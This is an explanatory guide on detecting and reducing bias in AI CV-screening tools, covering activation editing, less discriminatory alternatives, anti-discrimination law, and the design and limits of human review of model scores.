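A deployer replacing a model can choose a specialised decision model instead of a general language model. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested one such model, JEV, on 572 CVs. JEV predicted suitability about as well as leading generative models, gave more consistent results, and was up to 33 times faster and 67 times cheaper. It still showed small biases linked to names, and the study did not cover disability.

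Switching models may not help if they share a bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports significant penalties for candidates over 40 in several models from different developers, though the penalty was more than six times larger in GLM 4 than in Gemma 3. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* found that models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates, and women 13% more often than men. An employer that compared models only for sex and race bias could easily miss the penalties for age and disability.

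### Fine-tuning the model

An employer that has the model's weights can train it further, for example to give both versions of a matched CV the same score. This can change much more than the behaviour it targets. Alignment training is a form of fine-tuning, and *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* compared ten models before and after it. The advantage for women grew about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates more than doubled. Using the versions from before alignment training is not a solution, because they barely responded to qualifications.

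### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's activations while it was running, aiming to remove any usable signal of race or sex rather than tell the model to ignore it. They applied the method's four steps at every layer.

1. They ran the model on invented decision scenarios that differed in the person's race or sex and averaged the activations for each group. Call the two averages *r*₊ and *r*₋.
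2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, and scaled the list to length 1. This gives a direction *u* that separates the groups.
3. They calculated the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

4. When the model processed a CV, they shifted the activation *v* at every token to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

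They did this for race and sex together, subtracting one shift for each. Suppose the two groups average 6 and 10 along the direction for sex, so the midpoint is 8. An activation at 9.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 6.5 moves up by 1.5, so both end at 8. The simpler edit described earlier, which removes the direction completely, would set both to 0, a value the model may never produce on its own. The simpler edit severely impaired the Gemma 3 models, but moving activations to the midpoint left them usable.

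The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the bias from college affiliations, even though the directions came from scenarios that did not involve colleges. On MMLU, a general exam for language models, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

MMLU does not test how well a model judges CVs, and the edit sometimes changed how many candidates the model accepted. With the realistic prompts, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias. That cannot explain all of Gemma's 13.5-point rise, because closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group raises the average by only 6 points, or by 12 if the gaps for race and sex were both that large.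 After such an edit, an employer would have to reset its cut-off and check that the right people were passing.

Later studies support the general approach but report smaller gains or side effects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared activation editing with prompting and a low-compute form of fine-tuning on dialect bias in six models. Editing did best on every measure of bias, but one measure fell by only 7% to 21%. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) switched off selected internal features of a model. One version reduced gender and race bias by 9% to 10% but increased bias related to education by 75.5%. Neither study repeats the hiring test on a 2026 model, so an employer would have to check that the edit works on its own model.

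### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An employer can lose a Title VII case even over a job-related tool if it refuses a less discriminatory alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) gives the example of a credit model that is equally accurate but has a smaller gap in selection rates between men and women. Such alternatives often exist because many equally accurate models select different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) therefore rejects the assumption that reducing disparities must make a model less accurate, and argues that developers are best placed to search for alternatives. In the running example, the vendor can compare models and parsers, and the employer can compare criteria and cut-offs.

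Suppose the employer tries four alternatives on its 600 applications. Recruiters who cannot see the names or scores judge 90 women and 90 men qualified.

| Option | Women and men passed, out of 300 each | Impact ratio | Decisions matching the recruiters' | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 60 and 90 | 0.67 | 82.0% | 69 |
| Names removed | 66 and 87 | 0.76 | 82.5% | 66 |
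| Checklist of requirements | 81 and 90 | 0.90 | 84.2% | 52 |
| Cut-off of 6 for everyone | 120 and 135 | 0.89 | 77.5% | 30 |
| Another model | 87 and 90 | 0.97 | 75.8% | 74 |

The checklist is better than the current tool on both accuracy and impact ratio. Its accuracy advantage comes from only 13 decisions and could be chance, but it only needs to be about as accurate as the current tool. After seeing this table, the employer would struggle to justify keeping the current tool. The other model has the best ratio but makes more mistakes, so choosing it would involve a trade-off. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) treats such options as points on a Pareto frontier, the set of options where improving one measure means worsening the other.

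Lowering the cut-off rejects the fewest qualified people. It also passes many unqualified ones, which makes it look inaccurate, but a recruiter can still turn them down after reading their CVs. The recruiter would have 105 more CVs to read. For a first screen, lowering the cut-off may be a better choice than it seems from the accuracy figure alone.

### The legal limit on adjusting for groups

An American employer can't close the gap by giving women a cut-off of 6 and men 7, or by adding a point to every woman's score. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The act does not define such a test, but a score that decides who gets an interview probably counts.

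The law is less clear on whether an employer may choose a neutral rule because of its effect on groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. On a strict reading, an employer that replaces its screening tool to improve an impact ratio risks the same ruling.

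The law professor Pauline Kim takes a different view in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that lawyers should first ask whether a particular step discriminates against anyone, since designers can take race into account in many ways without discriminating. Her view fits the statute better, because an employer cannot look for a less discriminatory alternative without comparing results by group. The majority in *Ricci* also accepted that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before using it.

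It is therefore safer to adopt the checklist before the next vacancy than to discard a completed round because of who passed. If the employer must correct a round already under way, it should rescore everyone under the same rule and record the error it is fixing, such as the missing line about leave. Activation editing uses group data to find a direction but then moves everyone to the same midpoint, so it looks more like removing a factor than adjusting scores by group, though a court might disagree.

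EU law also allows limited positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a preference that allowed each candidate to be assessed individually.

### Checking that the bias has gone and has not moved

The employer should rescore the same 600 applications with the old and new versions, which shows exactly whose result changed. Comparing the old results with those from the next vacancy is a much weaker test. If 27% of 300 women and 30% of 300 men pass in that round, the gap has narrowed from 10 points to 3, but the standard error of that improvement is about 5 points. The employer should also test the fix on matched CVs that were not used to choose it, because the option that does best on one set of data does so partly by luck.

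The test has to cover groups that the fix did not target. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten small models, each time targeting bias about race, gender, religion or profession. The target improved significantly in 20.6% of cases. In 31.5% of the checks on other categories, the result got significantly worse. Their measure was

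score = coherence × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

where coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one, and *s* is the percentage in which it prefers a stereotype to its opposite. A model with coherence of 90 and *s* of 60 scores 72. If an edit brings *s* to an ideal 50 but lowers coherence to 70, the score falls to 70. A worse score can therefore mean a less capable model rather than a more biased one. The test also used short sentences instead of hiring decisions, so these percentages do not predict what would happen to a recruiting tool.

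*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) trains three models to reduce gender bias alone and compares their results on nine attributes before and after. An employer could test the checklist the same way. It might find that women's impact ratio rose to 0.90 while the ratio for applicants over fifty fell from 0.85 to 0.70, because one item asks for a recently issued certificate. The employer should also repeat the checks for combined groups such as older women.

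*AgentFairBench* (2026) also warns against comparing the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups with the noise between only two results. If eight groups' averages vary only by chance, that gap will on average be about 2.5 times the typical difference between two of them. An employer that overlooks this could conclude that a successful fix had failed.

The employer should also test the fix on the decision it will be used for. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether biases carry over from one task to another, and found that the effect of formal writing on loan decisions did not appear in hiring. A bank that corrects its loan tool has therefore learned little about its recruiting tool. Finally, the employer should remove required qualifications from some CVs and confirm that those CVs fare worse, since a tool can treat every group alike simply by ignoring qualifications.

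If no version passes these checks, the employer should stop using the score to reject people. Reading the other 450 CVs at three minutes each would take 22.5 hours. That is manageable for one vacancy, though recruiters have biases too.

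## Human review of model outputs

Before a decision, a recruiter can compare an application with the score a hiring tool gave it and correct errors that nobody has complained about. After a rejection, a reviewer can reconsider the case if the applicant objects. This later review is often easier because the applicant may know what is wrong, but it helps only people who object.

In the running example, the recruiter reads only the 150 CVs that scored 7 or higher. She can correct scores that are too high, but she can't correct the payroll applicant's 6, which is too low, because she never sees that CV.

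### Oversight and intervention in EU law

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

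Both articles are in the postponed part of the act. Neither specifies how many outputs overseers must check or what share of errors they should catch, and neither gives applicants a right to demand a review. An employer could still appear to comply if the trained recruiter it appointed never changed a score.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives applicants a right to human intervention after many solely automated decisions. Human involvement before a decision can take that decision outside Article 22, but under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, this involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2023 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved,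 but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

Colorado's act covers a tool only if its output materially influenced the decision. An employer might argue that its recruiter saw the score but decided independently. Under the rules adopted in November 2026, the employer has to produce evidence of that. Staney reports that the rules presume material influence if the output is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviewed it before or during the decision.

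The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than the output. Evidence that she had enough time, relevant expertise and the authority to conduct her own review also counts, as does a decision that went against the output. In the rules' example, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

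The employer therefore has no plausible rebuttal for the 450 unread applications, but it may have one for the 150 that the recruiter read. If a rebuttal succeeds, the act's disclosure and review duties do not apply to that decision, but the rebuttal is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, the state considered two versions of the test: whether the output had more than a trivial effect, and whether it was a substantial factor compared with the other information reviewed. The October draft used the second, which Byte Back had considered easier for employers to satisfy. Crenshaw still objected that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool, which weakens the incentive to review anything.

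He is right that agreement does not prove influence, but an applicant cannot tell agreement from deference, and only the employer can keep the necessary records. An employer that fails to rebut the presumption also faces only a modest burden, since it then owes the applicant a letter and a chance to seek review.

### The right to ask for a review

Under Colorado's act, a person who suffers an adverse outcome can request meaningful human review, meaning reconsideration by someone with the information, time and authority to overturn the result. The act protects job applicants who live in Colorado and people elsewhere whose access to an opportunity in the state is at stake. According to Staney, the employer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and the reviewer may not use AI.

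The right to human review applies only to the extent that review is "commercially reasonable". Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, asked in May whether an employer with thousands of rejected applicants would have to reconsider every decision. Applicants must request a review, so the number of reviews is likely to be much smaller than the number of rejections. PYMNTS reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request.

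Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, whose final wording may differ, deciding whether a review was reasonable meant weighing the harm and whether it was reversible against the cost of review, the deployer's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. The deployer had to prove that a review was unreasonable. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, and management could not steer the result.

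The draft also matched the review to the complaint. If the tool had malfunctioned, the reviewer could have it corrected and repeat the decision. If it had lacked important information, the reviewer would probably need to consider the applicant's own evidence. Some reviews could be narrow. If a shop refused someone a credit card, for example, the draft required the reviewer only to confirm that the tool had worked and that the credit score was below the threshold, so the review would not cover whether the threshold was sensible.

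California requires businesses to offer either an opt-out from the technology or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that solely assess someone's ability to perform in a job, provided they work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. An employer whose tool passes women at two-thirds the rate of men would take a risk by relying on this exception.

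### Whether people correct biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations, in 1,526 scenarios, with or without advice from a simulated AI. The CVs were of comparable quality, and names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. Participants selected each group at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice showed no racial preference. When the advice favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

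That figure is a maximum, and participants in an experiment may defer more than recruiters who have to work with the person they choose. But in certain conditions, some participants followed the biased recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand helped somewhat, raising the likelihood of choosing candidates who went against racial stereotypes by 13%.

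Even experienced recruiters who are sceptical of AI may accept its feedback when its recommendations are inconsistent, according to evidence cited in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024). In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs using AI. Those with the better AI assessed the CVs less accurately than those with a worse one, apparently because they paid less attention. If an employer improves its tool, its recruiters may therefore miss more of the remaining errors.

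Training has similar limits. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a small trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received correct advice from a language model averaged 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases averaged 73.3%, a large gap of 11.6 percentage points.

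The form of a model's advice also affects people's decisions. In *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making* (2022), Adam and colleagues asked 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, how to respond to mental health emergencies. A biased model's recommendations to call the police made participants more likely to do so for Black and Muslim people. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, participants' decisions remained unbiased. A recruiting dashboard that shows "seven months of payroll experience found" may therefore be safer than one that shows "do not interview".

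Some staff do correct software in practice. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) studied an American hotline where workers see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a family. Following the score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points. They could consider details of the case that the score did not capture, whereas Wilson's participants had little beyond a CV and a recommendation.

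### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation might help a reviewer notice that the tool relied on the wrong fact, or it might just make the tool's score look well founded. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) compared AI advice with and without explanations, using 457 hospital clinicians who were given descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model. Some of the advice was systematically biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

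| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that improvement was not statistically significant. A highlighted X-ray shows which areas influenced the model's output, but a clinician has to infer that age affected the diagnosis.

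Written explanations can be worse. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent. Models' explanations of their own answers are often incomplete, so a fluent one beside the 6 could make a recruiter more confident in a mistake.

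The best argument for explanations is that they can make outputs easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. For a CV, the equivalent would be to display the passage from which the tool calculated seven months beside the original document, so that a recruiter could see the misplaced dates at once.

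### A process for the 600 applications

The employer could start by having recruiters judge CVs before they see the model's scores. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that making people think before or while using AI advice reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer should not choose a review process based on which one its recruiters prefer.

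Suppose 105 applicants score exactly 6. The recruiter reads their CVs, the 150 that scored higher, and 45 drawn at random from the 345 that scored lower. At five minutes each, these 300 CVs take 25 hours. She records "interview", "reject" or "unsure" for each one, with a short reason. The system then shows her the score and the facts behind it. She can change her mind, but her first entry stays in the log, and a second recruiter settles any remaining disagreement with the score.

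The random sample matters because it includes people the tool rated well below the cut-off. If the recruiter would interview 3 of the 45, the best estimate is that the tool wrongly excluded 23 of the 345. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be from 5 to 63, so the employer should read more CVs before concluding anything. The 300 applicants whose CVs nobody reads still receive automated decisions and keep the rights that apply to those decisions.

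A different person should handle complaints. That reviewer needs the original CV, the text the model received, the hiring criteria and the applicant's objection. They also need half an hour for each case and the power to offer an interview without asking the recruiter's manager. The reply should address the applicant's evidence, for example, "Our software misread your dates, and your CV shows three years of payroll experience." A reply such as "we confirmed that the system operated normally" gives the applicant little reason for the decision.

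For a review to help a rejected applicant, the vacancy must also still be open when it ends. In a comment on the Colorado rules, summarised in Contestability, Thornhill also asks for protection against avoidable harm during a review and for records of what the reviewer actually considered. An employer that takes 45 days to review a rejection but fills the job in 30 can do little for the applicant beyond apologising. To avoid this, it could keep a few interview slots open or finish reviews before making an offer.

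### What an overturn rate can reveal

The overturn rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. Suppose the employer's reviewers overturn 2% of the tool's decisions. The tool may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving nearly everything. The rate depends on both:

overturn rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of the tool's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that reviewers overturn, and f is the share of correct decisions that they overturn by mistake. If f is 0.5%, an overturn rate of 2% is consistent with very different values of e, depending on c.

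| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Implied share of the tool's decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 15.8% |

The employer can plant errors to find out which row applies. It might tell staff that it does this from time to time, then mix 40 invented applications with deliberately wrong scores into the recruiter's queue. If she corrects 12, her catch rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as scrambled dates, because a recruiter who spots an absurd score may still miss a plausible one.

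The log of first judgements provides another check. If the recruiter marks 40 low-scoring applicants "interview" and changes 35 of them to "reject" after seeing the scores, she is probably deferring to the tool. Complaints are a poor basis for estimating the tool's overall error rate, because people who complain are more likely than others to have found a mistake.

A high overturn rate may mean that reviewers are correcting a bad tool, or that they are replacing sound decisions with their own prejudices. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a lenient bail recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. The employer should therefore compare overturn rates for women and men, and recalculate the impact ratio after review.

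### Whether review at scale becomes a formality

Employers buy these tools to save recruiters' time, and careful review uses up some of the time saved. Under pressure, a reviewer may do little more than click "approve". ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process, but a doctor cannot open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, whatever their qualifications or formal authority.

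In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look legitimate and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to front-line staff. He proposes that, before adopting a system, agencies justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

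The experiments support Green's argument about quick approval of a visible recommendation. They are weaker evidence against reviews in which people have independent information, as the child welfare workers did. Reviews prompted by complaints also avoid much of the problem of scale, because only some applicants ask for one and they can point to the error. An employer can reduce the work further by reviewing a sample closely instead of glancing at every output, though this leaves some individual errors uncorrected.

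Green's demand for evidence beforehand is reasonable for an employer too. Before the tool rejects anyone, the employer could run the planted-error test and decide what share of errors its recruiters must catch. If they catch only 30% of serious errors, the employer shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

A successful complaint should also lead to a search for similar cases. If the reviewer finds that the parser scrambled one applicant's two-column CV, the employer should convert and rescore every two-column CV, including those of people who never complained.
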